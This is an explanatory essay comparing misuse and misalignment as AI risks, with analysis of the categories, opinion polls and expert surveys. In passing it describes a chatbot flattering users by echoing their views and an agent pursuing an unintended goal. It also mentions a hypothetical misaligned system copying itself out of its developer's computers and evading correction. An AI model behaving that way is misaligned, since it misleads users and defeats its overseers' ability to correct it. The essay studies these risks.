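# Why people rank AI misuse above AI misalignment, and what evidence should move them

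## Decide what is being ranked

Misuse and misalignment dominate public argument about how artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm intentionally. In misalignment, an AI system pursues something that neither its developers nor its users intended. Many members of the public and many AI researchers worry more about misuse. The ranking matters in practice because the remedies differ. Keeping criminals from using a powerful system doesn't prevent misalignment when well-meaning people use it, and making a system do what its user wants doesn't prevent harm if the user wants to hurt somebody.

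Older technologies can also cause harm through misuse or by accident. The explainer *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, compares AI to fire, which an arsonist can use to burn down a village and which can also spread by accident and burn down a city. Unlike fire, however, advanced AI systems may have goals.

Before evidence can change the ranking, people have to decide which harms count as misuse, which count as misalignment, and what it means to rank one above the other. They rarely spell out these choices.

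### Four sources of harm and a test

An everyday case of misuse is cloning a grandson's voice to phone his grandmother and ask for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, documents such frauds. They range from people sending small sums to a fake relative to executives authorising transfers of millions.

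Human error means that a person who intends no harm sets up, instructs or supervises an AI system badly. For example, a driver switches on driver assistance and stops watching the road. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of AI incidents from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that American crash investigators call this "automation complacency". The driver sometimes shares the fault, because in many of the crashes the car handed back control less than one second before impact.

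A chatbot that flatters its users is an example of misalignment. Asked to judge an argument, it calls the argument strong if the user mentions liking it and weak if the user mentions disliking it. The developers wanted an honest opinion, but the people who rated answers during training tended to reward agreement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, cites an experiment in which the verdict matched the user's stated view 80% of the time.

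Harm from social structure arises from the way many people and organisations react to one another. Suppose job applicants use AI to send a hundred applications each instead of ten. Employers install AI filters to cope, so applicants send two hundred. Nobody has lied and every system works as designed, but finding a job has become harder for everyone, and an applicant who gives up the AI tool only makes their own chances worse.

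Two questions separate most cases. Who, if anyone, intended the harm? And did the system do what people asked of it?

| | The system did what people asked | The system did something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intended the harm** | Misuse | Misuse by an attacker who hijacks another person's system |
| **Nobody intended the harm** | Human error, or social structure | Misalignment, or plain malfunction |

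Each cell in the bottom row needs a further question. On the left, the question is whether a change by one person or organisation would have prevented the harm. If so, the cause was human error; otherwise it was structural. On the right, the question is whether the system pursued the wrong goal or pursued the right goal and failed. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents in which a faulty facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest. These were failures to achieve the right goal, because the software was matching faces, as its makers intended, but did it badly.

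Real cases often fall into more than one cell. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car to show how the diagnosis changes as one looks further back for causes. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a malfunction. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because its oversensitivity would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Switching it off was human error. The engineers, in turn, felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit, which is a structural cause. None of the three descriptions is false, so it makes sense to record every point at which a change would have saved the victim, not just the last one.

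Intention also comes in degrees. Hoffmann places it on a spectrum from unforeseeable side effects through negligence and recklessness to malice, and classes doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. A company that skips a safety test to save a month does not want anyone to die, so its negligence belongs with human error, however much blame it deserves. A commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads it as arguing that negligent but unintended events could make up a substantial part, perhaps most, of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe). Rohin Shah, the DeepMind plan's lead author, replied there that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

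### Agents, and aims that nobody chose

Misalignment is the hardest of the four to picture, because ordinary software does not seem to want anything. Two pieces of background help.

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human oversight, so a wrong step can do damage before anyone has looked at it. Agentic risk is the risk of harm from actions an agent chooses for itself while pursuing a goal.

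Training pushes a system towards whatever scores well. The score may reward the wrong thing, such as a convincing answer instead of a correct one, or it may fit several aims, and the system learns one that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

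This account doesn't require the system to be conscious or to wish anyone harm. "Pursues" describes what the system's behaviour steadily brings about.

### Where the main classifications draw the lines

Researchers have published several ways of dividing up AI risk, and they agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests.

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents. Misuse covered unethical use, most clearly malicious use, and accidents covered any harm from a system that behaved in unintended ways. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so they added a structural perspective, which they illustrated with the railways of 1914. On one contested reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though nobody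 had misused the trains and they ran as intended. The breadth of "accident" matters when using figures from the two-category scheme, because the term includes both a car that misreads its surroundings and a system that pursues the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to who, if anyone, has bad intent. They do this because defending against a hostile user takes different measures from defending against a hostile AI system. Two of their labels can mislead a newcomer. "Mistakes" are errors by the AI system, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Human error has no category of its own. "Misalignment" requires that the system *knowingly* cause harm, but a system counts as knowing if the reason for the harm lies anywhere inside it or its training.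 A loan-scoring model that marks down applicants from a minority is therefore misaligned, while a chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has only made a mistake, provided nobody told it about the funeral.

Within this scheme, Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well where there is no adversary. They make exceptions for military uses and for AI research that accidentally leads to a dangerous technology. The judgement covers only severe harm from the AI system's own mistakes, so it is not a finding that human error hardly matters.

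The *International AI Safety Report* groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from invented legal citations to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. But the report also acknowledges that a person might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, which would put the same outcome under malicious use. Bengio and colleagues say that the headings can overlap and don't cover every risk.

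Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 recorded incidents. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of systems built for something else, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a working system causes damage because of the setting it is used in. For example, Starbucks introduced scheduling software that matched shifts to expected customers. The software worked, but it left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes at short notice. By the test above, this looks like human error, since one company could have asked for steadier shifts, though pressure to cut costs may have discouraged it from doing so.

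She then checked the six mechanisms against a new random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports. AI failures were involved in 89, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, somebody meant to cause harm, but nobody could tell from outside whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to cause harm. That uncertainty matters when deciding whom to regulate but not when ranking misuse against misalignment, because in all 48 a person used AI to cause harm on purpose.

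The 89 failures don't measure misalignment either, because they include errors, breakdowns, declining performance and biased output, and the scheme has no separate category for systems that pursued the wrong aim. The biased loan model, for example, is an accident in the two-box scheme, misalignment for DeepMind and an AI failure for CSET. Changing the classification could therefore raise or lower the number of "misalignment incidents" considerably, even if the events stayed the same.

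A single event can also involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy it out of its developer's computers. Some writers would drop the distinction, but it is still useful for most purposes because it helps people decide whether to look for a culprit, a fault in the system, or both.

### What "higher" can mean

Even with the categories fixed, "misuse is the bigger risk" can mean at least six different things. It can mean that misuse is more likely to cause harm, would cause more severe harm, has a higher expected harm (probability multiplied by damage), or will cause harm sooner. It can also mean that misuse is more neglected, so another dollar or researcher would do more good there, or only that misuse worries the speaker more.

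Ranking risks by likelihood can give a different order from ranking them by severity. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extreme in severity, and a single scale can't capture both. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses the severity of each main risk and the current evidence for it, and finds that both vary from risk to risk.

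An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking can change. It compares two possible events in the next ten years. In the misuse event, criminals use AI to shut down hospitals. In the misalignment event, an AI system that manages power grids pursues the wrong goal and works around attempts to correct it.

| Meaning of "higher" | Misuse event | Misalignment event | Which ranks higher |
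|---|---|---|---|
| More likely | 40% | 2% | Misuse |
| More severe | 1,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths | Misalignment |
| Larger expected harm | 400 deaths | 2,000 deaths | Misalignment |
| Sooner | Possible from year 1 | Possible from year 5 | Misuse |
| More neglected (ten-year spending on prevention) | $2 billion | $200 million | Misalignment |
| More worrying (100 people asked) | 65 name it | 35 name it | Misuse |

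Two people could accept every figure in this table and still quarrel over which risk is bigger.

Expected harm is arguably the most neutral measure, since it takes in both probability and damage, but the ranking it gives is sensitive to the probability estimate. The misalignment event ranks higher only if its probability is above 0.4%, where both expected tolls are 400 deaths. At 0.3%, its expected toll is 300 and misuse ranks higher. Few people could say with confidence whether 2% or 0.3% is closer to the truth for an event that has never happened. The ranking also depends on the length of the period. The misalignment event cannot occur in the first four years, so misuse ranks higher on expected harm too over that period. A minister planning for one term of office may therefore reasonably rank the two differently from someone planning for a child's lifetime.

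If the misalignment event killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, a probability of one in 20 million would be enough to match the hospital attack's 400 expected deaths. A reader could conclude that existential risks should come first almost whatever their probability, or that multiplication is a poor guide when one of the numbers is a guess at a tiny probability. People who reach different conclusions here are disagreeing about method.

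In the example's spending row, society spends $5 million per expected death on the misuse event and $100,000 on the misalignment event, a fiftyfold gap. This gap is a reason to move money to misalignment only if money reduces the two risks about equally well. If nobody yet knows how to make the grid system safe, the next $1 million may still do more good in hospital security.

The table compares one event with another, but people's comparisons are usually less tidy. Misuse ranges from a cloned voice on the telephone to an engineered pandemic, and misalignment from a flattering chatbot to loss of control. Someone who compares everyday fraud with a machine takeover is comparing a typical case of misuse with the worst case of misalignment. This choice of cases almost guarantees that misuse will seem more likely and misalignment more severe. The answer is less obvious when the worst cases of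 each are compared. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that future AI agents with general intelligence pose catastrophic risks if they are misaligned, and create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse if they are aligned, meaning that they do what people want. If this is right, severity alone will not settle the ranking, which depends mostly on how likely each catastrophe is.

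## Read public polls for what they asked

Opinion polls measure the last of the six things that "misuse is the bigger risk" can mean, which is that misuse worries people more. The most direct comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It asked American adults which of two things concerned them more, and 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", while 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

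The same poll made headlines with another question, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", to which 73% said they were either very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%). That result is compatible with only a third picking autonomous agents as the bigger worry, because a person can fear two things and fear one of them more. The survival question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival, so it doesn't measure how many people fear rogue AI. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI's help can consistently answer "very concerned" and name humans as the bigger worry. At least a quarter of the sample must have both expressed concern and named humans, since 73% and 52% add up to 125%.

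The two options don't exactly match misuse and misalignment. "Used by humans to do harm" covers fraudsters and dictators, but some respondents may have been thinking of companies that put profit before safety, which is negligence. "Autonomous AI agents doing harm" covers an agent with a goal that nobody gave it, but also a drone that an army sends out to kill without further orders, which is misuse. The poll had no option for human error, so someone who mainly fears careless deployment had to choose one of these two or give no opinion.

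For an earlier AI poll in March 2026, Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults on randomly generated numbers. In a sample of about that size, chance would shift the gap between the two answers by roughly five points either way, so sampling error does not explain a 19-point lead. We can't tell whether the lead is growing, because Quinnipiac reports no earlier figure for humans against agents, though it does compare some other September results with March (53% now expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, against 55% then). Quinnipiac measured the 52–33 split only once, just after a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

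### How the format shapes the answer

A forced choice, such as Quinnipiac's question about humans and agents, makes people pick one of two or more worries. It records which way each person leans but not how far. If 100 people all rated their worry about misuse 9 out of 10 and their worry about rogue agents 8, a forced choice would split 100 to 0, while separate ratings would be nearly equal. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the September result that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The figures support only a weaker claim, that more Americans lean toward that worry than toward the other.

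Offering a middle option can also change a poll's results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys about AI in general. When Pew let people say they were neither more concerned nor more excited, 37% did, while 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose harm and 34% good. The middle option seems to have drawn mostly people who would otherwise have answered positively, though this isn't a clean test because the two questions differ in substance. Quinnipiac's published results for humans against agents contain no "both equally" answer. If it had offered one, either side might have lost more respondents to it.

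When a poll asks about each risk separately, people can say they worry about all of them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days before the Quinnipiac poll, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, although another worry was even more common. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that a third put AI acting on its own first, because people can worry about a risk without ranking it first.

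*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, reports more detailed ratings. In a study from October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns one at a time, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Every concern averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned") except the possibility that AI systems themselves suffer. People who worried about one item tended to worry about the rest, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A high score for any one item therefore partly reflects how worried a person is about AI overall, so the order of the items is more informative than how high they scored.

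Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. All three involve people using AI against other people. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came 7th, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at practically everything, came 13th. The order in the middle of the list means little because neighbouring items were too close to separate statistically, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12.

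These results support ranking misuse first less strongly than they appear to, because of how the items were described. The short definition of superintelligence called it a "hypothetical scenario", while the one for scams gave familiar examples, such as a faked voice of someone you know. About half of the participants also read a longer description of each item. For superintelligence, that description mixed misuse with misalignment by mentioning both a single person who uses such a system to control the world and a system that nobody can control. None of the 16 items simply described an AI system pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend.

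The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the participants came from an online recruitment platform, not a random sample of the population. Roser excludes polls of people who sign themselves up, citing one in which a fifth of the under-30s called the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew repeated the question with a randomly recruited American panel. A volunteer sample is better suited to comparing two versions of a question than to estimating what a country thinks.

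Unintended harm can also score highly when people rate it on its own. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes. Such outcomes include human error and ordinary side effects as well as misalignment, so the figure can't be compared with Quinnipiac's 33%. It does count against the idea that the public thinks AI is dangerous only when bad people use it.

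When people pick from a list, the result depends on what else is on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" goes too far, since a voter with two picks may also care about a third issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI was a low priority. It reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

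Open-ended questions don't suggest answers to respondents, but the pollster then has to sort the replies, a step called free-text coding. For *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (September 2025), Pew asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to explain their main reason in their own words. It sorted 27% of the answers under the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% under damage to accurate information, 17% under people's ability to control AI, and 11% under nefarious uses, including crime. Control ranks above misuse here, the reverse of Quinnipiac's order.

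But the reversal depends on how Pew sorted the answers. One respondent quoted under "information" worried that AI can create misinformation much faster than people can. Much misinformation is deliberate, so a different coder might have filed that answer under misuse. If every answer about information moved to misuse, and no answer was counted in two categories, misuse would rise from 11% to 29%. The control category is just as loose. Pew illustrates it with a man who feared that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about government, not about systems with aims of their own. Since each person gave only a main reason, the percentages also reflect what came to mind first, and many who wrote about lazy thinking may also fear criminals.

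### Polls that sound relevant

Some widely reported poll results are weaker evidence of how people rank misuse and misalignment than their wording suggests. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. They could want that because they fear rogue systems, or because they want a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis. Preventing misuse was not among the five policy goals in Labow's summary, so the result can't show whether people would rank misuse or misalignment first.

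YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious, but a respondent could have any risk in mind. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans also depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties differed by 22 points on whether AI is developing too quickly but gave similar answers about human control. In Pew's 2026 survey, they differed by only seven points on whether they were more concerned than excited about AI.

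| Poll | Format | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Forced choice | Use by humans against autonomous agents |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Separate worries | AI models acting on their own to harm people |
| Travis M., October 2025 | Separate ratings | Several kinds of misuse; ceding control; superintelligence |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026 | Separate ratings | Harmful unintended outcomes of any kind |
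| Labow, September 2026 | Separate priorities | Human control as a policy goal |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Single rating | AI risks in general |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likelihood, then two picks from a list | Extinction because of AI; AI as a political issue |
| Pew Research Center, September 2025 | Open answers | Control and nefarious use, as coded categories |

Job loss often tops the list of worries about AI, but it is neither misuse nor misalignment. In the March survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. An employer who replaces staff with software usually wants to lower costs, not to harm anyone, and the software does what the employer asked. By the test in the previous section, that is harm from social structure. A commentator who counts worries about job loss as worries about misuse, or about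 AI out of control, can produce almost any ranking. The same is true of Pew's largest category, the erosion of human abilities.

### Two studies of messages about AI risk

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harm it is already doing. If so, publicity about loss of control would lower concern about deepfakes and fraud, and poll results would partly reflect recent news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

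Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the prose similar across topics. Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment, the main question combined whether AI could cause a harm with whether it would. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and afterwards also asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

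The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The only result suggesting distraction came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual significance threshold. In the larger third experiment, the effect was a negligible 0.11 points in the other direction.

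The third experiment also helps show what people mean by "higher". Participants thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings are strange if one of the outcomes is human extinction, though a ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top. Still, the results suggest that people put present harms first largely because they think them more likely. The experiment did not compare misuse with misalignment, because its "immediate harms" included bias and job losses as well as misuse. It also measured people's views right after they had read a handful of headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. That could happen even if such talk doesn't distract readers.

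Trippenbach and colleagues instead studied which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages from a set of 18, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message appeared about three times per person on average, and people's picks determined its score relative to the others.

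Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, got a modest response. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The result doesn't show that Americans think extinction from AI is unlikely or unimportant. A message can fail because people disbelieve it, because it leaves them feeling helpless, or because it is clumsily worded. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower its average considerably. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", and without that line its average was about zero. The scores are also purely relative, so some theme has to come last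 even if all six move people. The result is useful to campaigners, its intended audience, but it is weak evidence of which risk the public thinks is greater.

### Why people answer as they do

These polls can't show why people chose their answers. Of the 52% who told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans, some may have lost money to a cloned voice. Others may hold the tool view, that AI has no aims of its own and so the danger lies in the people who use it. Still others may think that agents could do terrible damage but blame the person who launched them. Evidence of an AI system resisting correction should matter a lot to people who hold the tool view, but it need not matter to those who blame whoever launched the agent. The polls also can't show whether respondents who chose "autonomous AI agents" pictured office software or a robot from a film.

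Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people respond weakly to extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives. All three explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested them directly on AI.

In the Clearer Thinking data, Travis M. found no relationship between how much participants said they knew about AI and how worried they were, which is evidence against another popular explanation, ignorance. Only ten of the 403 participants called themselves experts, too few to show whether deep knowledge changes minds. Surveys of AI researchers are better suited to that question. Even a perfect poll of the public would measure worry, not danger. Either the 52% who named humans or the 33% who named autonomous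 agents could be wrong about which risk is greater.

### A checklist for the next poll

- Find the exact question and all the answer options. A headline about "AI threats" may rest on a question that never mentions misuse or loss of control.
- Check whether people had to choose between worries or could rate each one, and whether they could answer "both equally".
- Ask which cause each option names. "Threaten human survival" names none.
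- Take out job loss, and anything else that is neither misuse nor misalignment, before comparing totals.
- For open answers, read the quotations under each category and see whether you would have filed them there.
- Look up who took part, how the pollster found them and when. A random sample of 1,400 says more about a country than a far larger crowd of volunteers.
- Compare with an earlier wave only if the wording is the same.
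- Separate being worried from thinking something likely, wanting the government to act, and being willing to sign a petition.

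## Read surveys of AI researchers with their categories open

Three teams asked experts about their worries between 2023 and 2025, and each found more concern about harm that people do with AI than about harm from AI systems pursuing aims of their own. This ranking might seem a better guide to the danger than public polls, because AI researchers know the technology much better than most people who answer those polls. The lead ranges from almost nothing to eightfold, and much of that range comes from how one sorts the answers.

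### What 3,718 researchers wrote

The largest of these surveys comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected authors' names from 43,325 AI papers in a public archive and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 sets of answers.

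The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Only 4.3% of the people invited are in the results, and the team assumes some of them replied because they were already interested in the subject. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is a weak guide to opinion inside the companies that build the most advanced systems.

One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to an answer that mentioned several things. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control drew 4.0%, and existential risk 3.4%.

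O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a correction to the AI safety field, which they think dwells on long-term, speculative dangers. The figure shows that few researchers name extinction as their leading worry, but, like Pew's question about main reasons, it doesn't include anyone's second-ranked worry.

The team also infers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But in the same questionnaire, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed, which is hard to reconcile with that inference. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind, but that is still a large share for a group said to see AI as a normal technology.

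Among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. Hype was the top worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Part of the ranking therefore reflects how far people expect the technology to go, but misalignment is rarely the top worry even among researchers who expect AGI.

Respondents also ticked possible harms on a list that the team had taken from a survey of the British public. Researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Disinformation and cybercrime are deliberate, so on this question, too, both groups lean towards harm that somebody intends.

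### Sorting the same answers again

The code "misuse" covers "incorrect or inappropriate use of AI", which includes human error, such as a doctor trusting a chatbot's wrong diagnosis. Its sample answer instead suggests malicious use, calling AI a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands". The published totals don't show how the 9.9% divides between malicious use and human error, which makes the figure hard to compare with misalignment.

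Other codes have similar problems. The definition of malicious use mentions only members of the public and criminals, but in the sample answer the respondent also names armed forces and profit-hungry corporations, and dismisses the rogue computers of science fiction. The misinformation code covers any false content that AI spreads, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, but its sample answer is about fake videos that sway voters.

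Worries about AI systems escaping human control could fall under at least five categories: alignment and control, existential risk, "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Splitting a worry across several categories makes each one look small. One researcher drafted the categories from a tenth of the answers before the team refined them, and the paper gives no figure for how often two coders agreed.

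The table groups the published codes in four ways.

| Grouping | Harm by people using AI | Misaligned or uncontrolled AI |
|---|---|---|
| One code on each side | 10.6% (malicious use) | 4.0% (alignment and control) |
| Two codes on each side | 20.5% (malicious use, misuse) | 7.4% (alignment and control, existential risk) |
| Wide on the left, narrow on the right | 32.1% (malicious use, misuse, misinformation, manipulation, fraud) | 4.0% (alignment and control) |
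| Narrow on the left, wide on the right | 13.4% (malicious use, manipulation, fraud) | 12.0% (alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment) |

The lead is eight to one in the third row and nearly disappears in the fourth, although nobody's answer has changed.

All the sums in the table are upper limits, because an answer with two codes counts twice. The 50 published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes. Readers can check the double counting directly for only one group of codes. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but only "nearly 25%" of answers had at least one of them.

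The overlap could be larger elsewhere, since an answer about rogue AI wiping out humanity might well be coded as both existential risk and alignment. In the fourth row, the true share for misalignment is between 4.0%, if every answer with one of the smaller codes also has the largest, and 12.0%, if no answer has more than one of the codes. The share for deliberate harm is between 10.6% and 13.4%. Deliberate harm could therefore lead misalignment by more than nine points or trail it by about one.

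The fourth row comes closest to counting only intended harm as misuse, but it counts some answers as misalignment that may not be about it. The "safety" category collects unspecified fears that AI is unsafe, and the sample answer for "advanced AI" just calls AGI the most interesting worry. Existential risk could include a pandemic that terrorists design with AI. More of these researchers probably put deliberate harm first than put misalignment first, but we can't tell from the published codes whether the ratio is closer to 1.5 or 3.

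If human error is counted as its own group, overuse (3.3%), uncritical use (3.0%), irresponsibility (3.0%) and the lack of a human in the loop (1.9%) add up to 11.2%, slightly more than malicious use. Adding the whole "misuse" code brings the total to 21.1%. A headline saying that researchers fear misuse most could therefore be based largely on answers from people worried about carelessness.

### Specialists and the whole panel

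In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025 and reported it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

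This population differs from the London one. Participants needed at least two years' work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, lists among the participants staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, risk managers at large companies, and national policymakers. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

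The panel assessed 24 risks in two ways. Experts rated the severity of only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Separately, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list.

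The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment, which is listed in the study as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The figures are for a scenario in which governments and companies carry on as they are.

| Risk | Kind of harm | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Named in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or misalignment | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
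| Competitive dynamics | Social structure | 3.49 | 16.6% | At most 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | Social structure | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | Unintended error | 3.44 | 12.8% | At most 21.6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | At most 3.44 | About 17% | At most 21.6% |

Misalignment is outside the top five on both measures. The other top concerns were disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%). But misalignment ranks higher by chance of catastrophe than by the average. Specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 9% with "pragmatic" safety measures in place, down 8 points from an implied 17% or so without them. That is higher than for false information and about the same as for competitive dynamics.

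A risk can have a lower average and a higher chance of catastrophe only if the experts also gave more weight to its mild outcomes. Misalignment specialists thought misalignment was more likely than false information to do little damage, and also more likely to do an enormous amount.

Specialists rated the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, the clearest case of misuse, only about four percentage points higher than the chance from misalignment. The 95% interval for the weapons figure runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the ratings hardly separate the two risks. With pragmatic measures, the figures are 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 9% for misalignment.

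The severity ratings are harder to compare because different people gave them: 125 experts who claimed expertise in misalignment and 84 who claimed it in weapons and cyberattacks. People who choose to work on a danger may think it worse than others do, and one group may exaggerate more than the other. The top-three question avoids this problem because everyone chose from the same list, but most experts were then judging risks outside their field, where recent news may influence them more than knowledge does.

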